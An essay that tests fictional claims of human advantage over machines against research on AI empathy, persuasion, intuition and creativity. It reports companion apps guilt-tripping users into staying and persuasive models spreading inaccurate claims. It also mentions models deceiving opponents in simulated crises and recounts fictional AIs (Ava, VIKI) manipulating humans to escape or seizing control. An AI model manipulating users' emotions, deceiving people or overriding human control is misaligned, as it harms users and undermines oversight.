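The models might have remembered the answers, since the questions for three of the tests are available online. But copyright restricts publication of the questions about helpful thoughts at work, and the models led by 30 points on those. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people each took an old test and its new version. They averaged 62% on the old tests and 63% on the new ones, although individual tests came out much too easy or too hard. Other readers judged that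 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any of the old ones, so a program that only recited old answers could not have written them.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The human scores came from earlier studies, mostly of university students. Experts or psychological theories determined the correct answers, so a high score means agreement with Western textbook answers. The written questions also supply the relevant facts in a few clear sentences, whereas real people hide things, change the subject and say they're fine when they aren't. None of the questions involves predicting whether a particular woman will abandon her city for a particular man, which a human psychologist could hardly do either.

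Still, these results contradict the premise in its general form. Alpha 60's design is also odd for a machine that has to govern people, because its makers removed the vocabulary of emotion from the city and so lost most of the evidence about what the citizens might do. Developers of language models, by contrast, train them on love poems, divorce advice and whatever other text they can collect.

### Who gives better comfort

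Comforting people means changing how they feel, so it tests influence as well as understanding. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants compared replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than the human ones, even when the human writers were trained crisis responders and participants knew which replies came from the AI.

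These readers were judging comfort meant for somebody else. The last study in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) was closer to real life. In it, 148 people described six situations of their own for which they wanted an empathetic reply, and chose a human or an AI to write each reply. They chose a human 58% of the time. Later they received a reply from each source they had chosen. They rated the AI's reply about a quarter of a point more empathetic and said it made them feel more heard.

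Three earlier studies in the series used imagined situations and found the same pattern, with people choosing a human 57% to 62% of the time. The AI's lead in empathy ratings was 0.83 points in one study against replies by undergraduate research assistants, but only 0.18 against replies selected for quality, some of them by crisis responders. The AI also had no reliable lead over good human replies when people rated how connected they felt to the writer or how authentic the reply seemed.

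Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, separated the components of empathy. They used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote half of them and GPT-4 wrote the other half, and earlier readers had found them all very human. Readers were randomly told that the author was a person or an AI, though some in the first experiment were told nothing about the author. The first experiment had 641 participants and the second had 500.

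GPT-4's advice scored higher for recognising the friend's emotional state (d = 0.50 in the first experiment and 0.68 in the second) and for seeming motivated to help. But it had no advantage when readers rated whether the author seemed to have had similar feelings or experiences. In the second experiment, which made the labels harder to overlook, calling the author an AI lowered that rating from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5. Readers apparently distinguished between understanding a feeling and sharing it, much as the three abilities would suggest.

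All these studies compare a few sentences written by an AI with a few written by a stranger, and a stranger's sentences are a poor substitute for a friend who remembers the last break-up and brings food.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is a harder task because the person may resist. In "Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Three rounds of conversation reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

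In "On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4" (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When the model had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it beat human debaters in 64% of the debates where one side was more persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as people.

Neither experiment shows that the models won by appealing to people's emotions, and a much larger one suggests that they may not need to. "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, and those claims were more often wrong. Tailoring messages to each person added little. Alpha 60 might have persuaded Natacha to stay in Alphaville by confidently giving her many reasons.

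### The machine that uses affection

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) reverses *Alphaville*'s ending. Nathan, the head of a technology company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote house to judge whether a robot named Ava is conscious. Ava flirts with Caleb, confides in him and warns him not to trust Nathan. Caleb reprograms the locks so that she can escape. Nathan then explains that he was actually testing whether Ava could use Caleb to get out. Ava stabs Nathan with the help of another robot and leaves Caleb locked inside the house.

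Garland doesn't settle whether Ava feels anything. She smiles as she leaves, when nobody is there to see it, so perhaps she does. But Caleb's capacity for love lets her escape in either case, because he changes the locks based on what he believes about her feelings.

Nathan made it easy for Ava by picking Caleb, a lonely man without a family, and designing her face using his pornography searches. Yet people become attached to much cruder systems. Festor and colleagues cite surveys in which 52% of Americans aged 13 to 17 regularly used AI for conversation and a third of people in Britain had used it for emotional support. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

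Some companion apps already exploit this attachment. De Freitas and colleagues, in "Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" (2025), examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six popular apps said goodbye. In more than a third, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye when the app used such tactics as when it replied with an ordinary farewell. They stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. This is direct evidence that a machine can influence people through their emotions, although sending a few more messages is a much smaller step than opening a locked door.

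The effect on people's lives is less clear. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults for four weeks in a randomised experiment on chatbot use. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to spend with it, so loneliness may have been a cause of heavy use as much as a result.

### What shared feeling might still do

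The best defence of Alphaville concerns loyalty. Perhaps Alpha 60 could have understood Natacha perfectly and still lost her, because she trusted someone who could be hurt as she could. People who share a danger have a reason to rely on one another that clever talk doesn't give them. If nobody believes a machine is afraid or in love, it might understand such a group very well but never be able to join it.

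Some evidence supports this. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, presents nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to Hebrew University (2025). People rated the same AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them. Ratings fell even when people only suspected that the sender had used AI. Believing that the sender was human made the most difference for messages that expressed shared emotion and care, and people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human. Festor and colleagues recount that some would wait considerably longer for a human reply rather than take an AI's immediately.

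One possible reason is that people give up their own time to listen. When a friend listens for an hour, it shows that you matter to them. In one study by Wenger and colleagues, perceived effort raised the ratings of human replies more steeply than those of AI replies. But people also thought that the AI had made more effort, which fits poorly with this explanation.

The preference for humans is also far from unanimous. In two of the four studies by Wenger and colleagues, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. A resistance movement against Alpha 60 could not assume that all its members would rather confide in a human.

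And the advantage depends on people knowing whether they are talking to a person or a machine. In an experiment that Festor and colleagues describe, people wrote about a painful situation and received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. When they believed that a person had written Bing Chat's reply, they felt more heard than when they received a reply that a person had actually written. A machine that could pass for human in writing might therefore receive trust that people mean to give only to each other.

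## Intuition beats logic: Kirk and Spock

In "Charlie X", a *Star Trek* episode from September 1966, Captain Kirk checkmates Spock at three-dimensional chess. Spock concedes that Kirk's "illogical approach to chess does have its advantages on occasion". Spock has a human mother and a Vulcan father, and Vulcans suppress their emotions and try to live by logic. Although he isn't a machine, he often plays the part that the defeated computer plays in other stories, relying on calculation while Kirk succeeds by following a hunch.

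*Why Spock is Not Rational*, a chapter of an e-book on AI, objects that a method that wins at chess cannot be irrational for somebody who wants to win. If hunches win more games than slow analysis, a rational player will use hunches.

Memory Alpha's *The Corbomite Maneuver*, an entry in a fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia, recounts an episode from November 1966 in which a gigantic ship traps the *Enterprise*. The ship's commander, Balok, gives the crew ten minutes to prepare for death. When Kirk asks for options, Spock compares their position to a lost game of chess. Kirk decides they are playing poker instead. He tells Balok that the *Enterprise* carries corbomite, a made-up substance that supposedly destroys any attacker. The deadline passes and Balok doesn't fire.

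Spock's advice is poor by his own standards. If doing nothing means certain death, a bluff with one chance in a hundred of working is the better choice, and Spock could have worked that out with arithmetic rather than emotion. Chess is also the wrong comparison, because chess players can see the whole board and Balok could not be sure what was aboard the *Enterprise*.

The episode also doesn't establish that the bluff saved anyone. Balok is a small, friendly alien who was frightening the crew with a puppet to find out their real intentions, so he may never have meant to fire. According to Memory Alpha, a draft from May 1966 didn't mention chess or poker, and Kirk simply decided to bluff, so the contest between a logical game and an intuitive one was added later.

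### Counting Spock's mistakes

Julia Galef, who writes about reasoning, checked how accurate Spock's predictions were for her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021). Jackson reports in *Expert says Spock is a 'caricature' of rationality* that Galef searched all the transcripts she could find for words such as "odds", "chance" and "probably", and noted every prediction Spock made that had a known outcome. When Spock called something impossible, it happened 83% of the time. The surer he was that something would happen, the less likely it was to happen.

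Jackson doesn't give the total number of predictions, so the 83% could come from as few as five wrong predictions out of six. The pattern is still strange. Random guesses would show no link between confidence and results, but Spock's forecasts are wrong so often that Kirk could do very well by assuming the opposite.

Spock is the model for what the website TV Tropes calls a straw Vulcan, a supposedly logical character written to reason badly so that emotion or intuition looks better than logic. Galef used the term in a 2011 talk, transcribed in *Communicating rationality to the public*, and listed five false rules that such characters follow. They expect everyone else to be rational, wait for complete information before deciding, never trust intuition, have no emotions, and value only what they can measure.

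Spock follows the rule about other people in "The Galileo Seven", where he is stranded on a planet with a shuttle crew. He arranges a show of force to scare off hostile aliens, and is baffled when they get angry and attack. The ship's doctor, McCoy, blames Spock's logic. But Spock has served for years with people who get angry, and a logical person would have learned from that.

*In Defence of Spock*, a tongue-in-cheek forum post, replies that viewers see a biased sample of Spock's predictions. The *Enterprise* survives countless dangers, so its science officer can hardly be incompetent. Perhaps he is usually right, but his correct predictions make dull television, so nobody broadcasts them. The post calls this Berkson's paradox, a statistical effect in which the way a sample is chosen creates a misleading link between two things, here Spock's confidence and the outcome.

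A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose Spock makes 3,000 forecasts, 1,000 at each of three levels of confidence, and is perfectly calibrated, so that events he gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time, and so on. The producers televise all the big surprises but very few of the other outcomes.

| Spock's estimate | All forecasts: event happens | All forecasts: it doesn't | Televised: event happens | Televised: it doesn't | Share that happen on television |
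|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 990 | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 99% | 990 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 17% |

Viewers see 44 of the 3,000 forecasts. In those 44, Spock's confidence runs exactly backwards, though his judgement was perfect.

The defence works only if Spock uses "impossible" to mean "about 1%", which is a charitable reading because he prides himself on precision. A comment under the post adds that the dramatic forecasts are the ones that matter. Someone who correctly predicts 365 sunrises but is wrong about the year's one asteroid impact is a bad forecaster. Another comment suggests that the ship survived because Kirk kept overruling Spock.

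Spock is fictional, so he made no forecasts beyond the televised ones. This makes little difference to viewers, who see careful reasoning fail far more often than it would in life, whether the writers selected the failures or invented them.

### How experts see the right move

Intuition can be useful even though *Star Trek* portrays logic badly, and the best case for it is much stronger than anything in the series. The applied mathematician Stuart Dreyfus and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, based that case on how people learn skills. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, a report for the US Air Force, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) argued that learners start by following rules and eventually act without them. A beginner at chess adds up the value of the pieces, while an expert has seen so many positions that a move comes to mind immediately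 in a new one.

In a later version, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) cites an estimate that an expert can distinguish about 100,000 types of chess position. He also describes an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud to him at about one a second. Kaplan still "more than held his own" against a slightly weaker master.

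In *Expertise and Intuition*, the psychologists Gobet and Chassy point out that the brothers' account does not establish how much weaker the opponent was, or how well Kaplan played when he wasn't doing sums. In larger, controlled experiments they cite, a distracting task made chess players' moves substantially worse. But Gobet and Chassy agree that fast intuition exists. In one of Gobet's studies, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds each, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%.

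Hubert Dreyfus and Herbert Simon disagreed about how intuition works. Dreyfus thought that experts grasp a situation as a whole, in a way that no one can break down into features and rules. Simon, a psychologist and a founder of AI research, thought that experts recognise familiar patterns, each linked in memory to an action that has worked before. On Simon's account, a machine could have intuition too.

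In 1972, Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs that search through possible moves could not reach expert level in complex games. By 1992, many researchers had turned to neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. He doubted these too, writing that the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail".

### Chess and Go

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined around 200 million positions a second and judged them by a formula that its programmers had largely written and tuned by hand. Deep Blue had nothing like Kasparov's feel for a position, so its victory refuted the claim that a program could not reach expert level by searching. In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a program that ran on an ordinary personal computer. Gobet and Chassy recall that grandmasters commenting on the last game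 thought some of its manoeuvres primitive until their purpose became clear.

Go was a better test of intuition than chess. A player has roughly 250 possible moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so searching soon becomes hopeless without a good sense of which moves to consider. Strong players often can't explain that sense except by saying that a move looks right.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned it from examples. Its developers trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the next move, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. Another network learned to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo also looked ahead, mainly along lines of play that its networks favoured. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. An amateur later found a way to beat a similar program.

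AlphaGo's method resembles the Dreyfus brothers' own description of how a chess master plays. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) quote the passage, from the 1980s, in which the master "puts calculation in the service of intuition", looking ahead to new positions and then judging them by intuition.

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a purer version of Kaplan's experiment in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" (2024). They trained a network on ten million chess games, with moves scored by a conventional chess program. The network chose its moves without searching through possible replies. In fast games against people online, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. This supports Simon's view that pattern recognition can produce very good moves by itself.

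Stuart Dreyfus also argues that people become experts only if they care. Competent performers feel elated when a risky choice works and brood over it when it doesn't, and he thinks these feelings replace the rules with intuition. He cites research in which student nurses who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving. People may need feelings to learn from their mistakes, but not all learning requires them. AlphaGo improved without any sign of such feelings, because an algorithm changed the strengths of its connections after it won or lost.

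Expert intuition also depends on experience of similar cases. Scientific American's *The Cognitive Science of Star Trek* applies the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work to Kirk and Spock, arguing that hunches can work in chess but not in the stock market, which has no stable patterns to recognise. Kirk had played a lot of chess, but he had never met one of Balok's people, so he had little basis for a hunch about whether they would fall for a bluff.

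### Bluffing by arithmetic

In another episode, Memory Alpha notes, Spock says that Vulcans do not bluff. A logical poker player would have to. Suppose the pot holds $100, and a player who has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one bets another $100. An opponent who calls the bet wins $200 if it is a bluff and loses $100 if it isn't. If *b* is the share of these bets that are bluffs, calling earns on average

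200*b* − 100(1 − *b*)

dollars. This is zero when *b* is 1/3. With one bluff for every two strong hands, the opponent gains nothing by calling and nothing by folding. A Vulcan who never bluffed would win less, because opponents would learn to fold whenever he bet.

A complete game is far too complicated to solve this way by hand, but a computer program can approximate the answer by playing against itself. After each hand, it works out how much better the alternatives would have done, and it chooses the better ones more often in future. It learns to bluff without being told to, because bluffing wins money.

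In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used a method of this kind to beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. Its successor, Pluribus, played the more common six-player game. Brown and Sandholm report in "Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker" (2019) that Pluribus played 10,000 hands over twelve days, against five professionals at a time, and won by a clear margin.

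These programs bluffed without reading faces or knowing what fear is. But the rules of their game list every permitted action, whereas Kirk had to invent a substance and a story to go with it. A current language model can easily invent such a story, and models have deceived their opponents in simulated international crises.

### Choosing without feeling

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made a different case for emotion, based on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They could still perceive, speak and reason normally, but their jobs and relationships fell apart. In her talk on straw Vulcans, Galef retells the story of a patient who had to choose between a pen and a wallet as a gift. He took about twenty minutes to pick the wallet, then left a message asking to exchange it for the pen.

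Damasio explains this by proposing that people choose partly by sensing how they feel about each option. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) had people draw cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly when they were about to choose a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such reaction and kept choosing badly. Maia and McClelland (2004) later asked players more detailed questions and found that they usually knew which decks were better. The feelings may therefore accompany knowledge rather than come before it.

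Lack of feeling can also help. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient who drove safely along an icy road where other drivers panicked and braked, but who spent almost half an hour the next day weighing two possible dates for an appointment.

Galef accepts that Spock's view of emotion is incomplete. She argues that without feelings, people would have no goals and no reason to do anything. But this applies to people. In Damasio's account, their feelings give each option a value and end the weighing. AlphaGo did both without feelings. One of its networks estimated each side's chance of winning, and the program played a move when its time ran out. A tie need not stop a program, and it need not have stopped Herbie. The patient with the pen and the wallet had lost part of the system his brain uses to make choices, but a program designed to compare scores has no such damage.

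### Knowing what to ignore

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined robots that were indecisive for another reason. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't work out that the bomb will come along.

Its designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The next robot, R2D1, can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones. When the designers shout at it for doing nothing, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and it is still outside the room when the bomb goes off.

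Dennett called this the frame problem, borrowing the name of a narrower puzzle that the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969. A robot that reasons by logic needs rules for what its actions change and what they leave unchanged. If it has only the rules that painting a box changes the box's colour and that moving a box changes its position, it can't prove that a red box is still red after a move. It needs an extra rule for almost every pair of an action and a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that makes nearly 100,000 rules, most of them stating something obvious, such as that opening the fridge doesn't change the colour of the kitchen.

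Programmers would like to replace them with a single default assumption that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this, because in it a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers developed other logics that allow exceptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical puzzle as more or less solved.

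Dennett's wider problem is harder, because relevance depends on the task. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. It needs to notice that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that a patch of shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write rules for recognising each situation, but those rules would need further rules to pick out the situation's relevant features. Hubert Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".

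People manage this all the time, which makes it the most serious argument for human common sense over calculation. Yet Dennett didn't think it proved that machines can't be intelligent. In his view, anyone who wants to explain thinking, including human thinking, faces the frame problem, and people also overlook obvious flaws in their plans. He concluded that an intelligent robot would need a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", without first going through all of it.

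Language models come fairly close to that. As a typical model writes, it uses what it learned in training to calculate how much weight to give each earlier piece of the text. It doesn't compile a list of things to ignore. If somebody asks a current chatbot how to wheel a birthday cake out of a room on a trolley that also holds an open tin of paint, it will usually suggest removing the paint first and won't mention the colour of the walls.

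*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turned the frame problem into a written prompt for such models. That would have made no sense with the robots of 1984, whose designers had to supply every ordinary fact by hand.

Philosophers can still ask how the models do it, even though the ability works without an explanation, as human common sense always has. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant in a given context. Training a network that usually responds well does not explain how it does so, and some philosophers argue that the problem arises for neural networks too.

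Language models don't always apply common sense. In "GSM-Symbolic" (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last batch are a bit smaller than average. Some models of the time subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Early in 2026, a question circulated online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Several well-known chatbots recommended walking because it was so close, even though the car had to be there.

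Reasoning models do sometimes think for too long, like R2D1. But the chatbots that recommended walking answered promptly and missed an obvious consequence, as R1 did. An opponent probably couldn't beat such a machine by waiting for it to freeze.

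## A machine cannot create: I, Robot

In Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004), Detective Del Spooner interrogates a robot called Sonny about the death of its designer, Alfred Lanning. Spooner calls Sonny "an imitation of life". In IMDb's version of the dialogue, he then asks, "Can a robot write a symphony?", and whether a robot can turn a canvas into a masterpiece. Sonny replies, "Can you?"

Very few people have ever written a symphony worth hearing. Spooner can't write one, and neither can most of the audience, yet he treats originality as something that people have and machines lack.

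The film also gives Sonny some of the abilities Spooner says he lacks. Sonny has dreams, and he draws one so exactly that Spooner can find the place it shows. But the picture may not be Sonny's own work, because Lanning left Spooner a trail of clues and may have planted the dream as one of them.

The defeated machine is VIKI, the computer that controls the manufacturer's newest robots. The robots are supposed to obey Asimov's three laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or let one come to harm. VIKI decides that people will wipe themselves out unless somebody restrains them, so her robots impose a curfew. In *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, Mukerji doubts that the three laws justify this. VIKI seems to be following an extra law that puts humanity as a whole above individual people. If so, she has come up with an idea that surprises almost everyone,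 even though machines supposedly cannot create.

Spooner distrusts robots because one of them saved him from drowning and left a young girl to die. It had calculated that he had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%. Spooner thinks a human being would have known to try to save the girl. Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, considers whether the robot miscalculated, since a child has more life ahead of her. But for the calculation to favor the girl, saving her would have to be worth about four times as much as saving him. If Spooner had 45 years left and the girl had 70, trying to save him would preserve about 20 years of life on average, and trying to save her about 8. Grau concludes that Spooner really objects to the robot's calculating at all.

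VIKI insists, "My logic is undeniable" (quoted on Movie Mistakes). Sonny, who can disobey the laws because Lanning built him that way, understands the logic but finds the plan too heartless. He gets a dose of microscopic machines from a laboratory, and Spooner injects them into VIKI's core.

Nobody in the film refutes VIKI, and Grau points out that it gives no reason to think her calculations are wrong. He objects that benefiting others cannot make up for harming one person, which is a better objection than Spooner's. It is an objection to VIKI's goal, so it would apply equally to a dictator who wrote excellent symphonies.

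The plot does rely on human originality in one place. VIKI watches Lanning closely, so he arranges his own death to bring in a detective who hates robots. VIKI controls the building and a whole city's robots, but she doesn't see what he is doing until it is too late.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The classic statement that a machine cannot create dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the long notes she added, *Notes by the Translator*, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. This was a fair description of a machine designed to be controlled by punched cards.

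Yet Lovelace might have answered Spooner's question about the symphony with a cautious yes. She thought the engine might compose elaborate pieces "of any degree of complexity or extent" if somebody could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could handle. She also imagined people making up formulas for the engine to work on, which might produce results nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she expected little from this beyond amusement. On her account, credit for the music would presumably go to whoever worked out the rules.

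Turing (1950) considered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked how anyone can be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Others claimed that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines frequently surprised him, often because he had done his own calculations carelessly. He thought the claim wrongly assumed that a person who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, for example, without discovering the best opening move.

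Surprise is a low standard, though, because a roulette wheel can also surprise people. Turing gives a more useful reply later in the paper, where he proposes building a program that resembles a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He compares most human minds to a pile of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction, because each idea they receive produces, on average, less than one new idea. In a few minds, a single idea sets off a whole theory. Turing asks whether a machine could be made to do the same, and admits that he has no convincing argument that it could.

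Today's language models learn from examples, much as Turing suggested. A user who has no idea how to write a sonnet can order a model to write one about a tax return. Lovelace's remark therefore doesn't describe these models, but they might still produce only poor or borrowed sonnets.

### Average answers and the best answers

Psychologists usually call something creative if it is both new and valuable. This excludes a page of random letters, which is worthless, and a reliable pancake recipe, which isn't new. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) uses a finer set of 26 criteria by which people judge ideas, including novelty, usefulness and context.

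Whether machines are as creative as people also depends on how we compare their outputs. Suppose 100 people each write a poem about the sea, and a language model writes 100 more. The model's poems might be better on average even if a person wrote the best one. The human poems might also differ more from one another.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, used a test in which people name ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A computer scores each list by the average distance between the words' meanings, estimated from how words occur together in a large body of text. "Cat, treaty, magnesium" would score much higher than "cat, dog, hamster". The researchers compared lists from 100,000 people with 500 lists from each of a range of models released between January 2023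 and June 2025.

Several models beat the average person. None reached the average score of the top half of people, and the top 10% were even further ahead. But a model can fall short of the top half's average and still beat most people. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 21% of people score above that average. Raising a setting called temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often. With it raised, GPT-4's average score was higher than the scores of 72% of people.

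The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because it sets people's best lists against all of a model's lists, good and bad. Since each list counts once, some of the people in the top half were probably just lucky that day. Finding out who produces the best lists would require comparing the top lists from both groups.

*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) uses a more convincing group of elite humans, because it selected them by occupation rather than by test score. On a test of word associations, 20 leading models did about as well as a representative sample of American adults, but professional actors did better than both.

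Machines may do better at producing useful ideas. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compared teams of language models with teams of people on six practical problems that called for ideas both new and useful. Human judges, who did not know which teams had produced the ideas, rated the models' ideas substantially higher, and the models also led among the top-rated ideas. But human teams may be a weak comparison. Psychologists have known for decades that people often think of more ideas working separately than in a group, where they have to wait their turn and may worry about looking silly.

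In a common test of creativity, people think of unusual uses for an everyday object. Using a brick as a paperweight would be more creative than building a house with it, according to *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* found GPT-4 more original than people on this test and two others, though all three are far simpler tasks than composing a symphony. Not every comparison favours the machines, and *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls the field's findings contradictory, probably because researchers use different methods.

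### Poems and stories without the author's name

Readers tend to mark down work that they think a machine made, so a fair test has to hide the author. Porter and Machery did this in "AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably" (2024). They showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets and ChatGPT's imitations of those poets. The readers correctly identified whether a human or a machine wrote each poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated the imitations higher than the originals on average. Most of these readers were not poetry experts, and the imitations were easier to understand.

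Experts have been more critical. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite a study in which stories by language models passed a set of creative writing tests three to ten times less often than stories by professionals. In their own comparison of haikus and film synopses, the human texts brought together ideas that were further apart in meaning than those in GPT-4's texts, but a computer did all the scoring and the human writers were probably skilled.

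"Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers" (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages that graduates of leading creative writing courses and three chatbots wrote in the style of 50 award-winning authors. When the chatbots worked from ordinary instructions, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for the AI's writing quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87.

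This reversal shows that a model can write prose that experts value, which is half of the definition of creativity. But the task was imitation, so it did not test the other half, novelty. A good imitation of an author is not supposed to be new in the way that the author's first book was.

### The same few ideas

Language models look least creative when someone reads many of their answers in a row. In the word test, more than 90% of the lists by GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, contained the word "ocean". GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. People's most common word was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of their lists.

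These figures exaggerate the difference, because they compare one program answering 500 times with 100,000 different people. A person who forgot each attempt before starting the next might also keep writing "elephant". Raising GPT-4's temperature made it repeat itself less and improved its scores, so it could produce good answers beyond the words it used most often.

But different models also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in "Artificial Hivemind", asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each. Nearly all the answers were variations on two metaphors, time as a river and time as a weaver. Asking a second chatbot for a fresh idea may therefore not help much. This is probably partly because companies train their models on similar text and then adjust them to give answers that people rate highly, which discourages odd ones.

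The sameness can spread to people who use the models. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

### New mathematics

Mathematics allows a stricter test of originality, because a proof is either correct or not, and specialists usually know whether anybody has solved a problem before. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface.

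A square grid is a good start. If the lines are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four others exactly one unit away. If the lines are a fifth of a unit apart, it has twelve. Five steps along a line make one unit, and so does a diagonal move of three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². If the lines are 1/65 of a unit apart, it has 36.

By using finer spacings for larger grids, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any positive number ε, the number of pairs is less than *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

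The model proved this false. For some fixed ε, arrangements of more and more points keep exceeding the limit, so their lead over the grid eventually grows without bound. Many mathematicians had expected Erdős to be right. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. People posed the question and built the model, but OpenAI could not have given it the instructions Lovelace's engine would have needed, because nobody knew how to find the answer.

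A result from July 2026 makes it hard to believe that fast machines simply try everything. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It holds that if the formulas stretch space by the same amount everywhere, other formulas of the same kind can always undo them. With the help of Anthropic's model Fable, somebody found formulas in three dimensions for which this fails. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), remarked that the example is extremely quick to check but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

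On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a smaller space that a transformation carries into itself. When a globe spins, for example, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether a well-behaved transformation must always have one in a Hilbert space, the kind of infinite-dimensional space that physicists use in quantum mechanics. They had already built transformations without one in other infinite-dimensional spaces, and Claude's paper gives the first example in a Hilbert space. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

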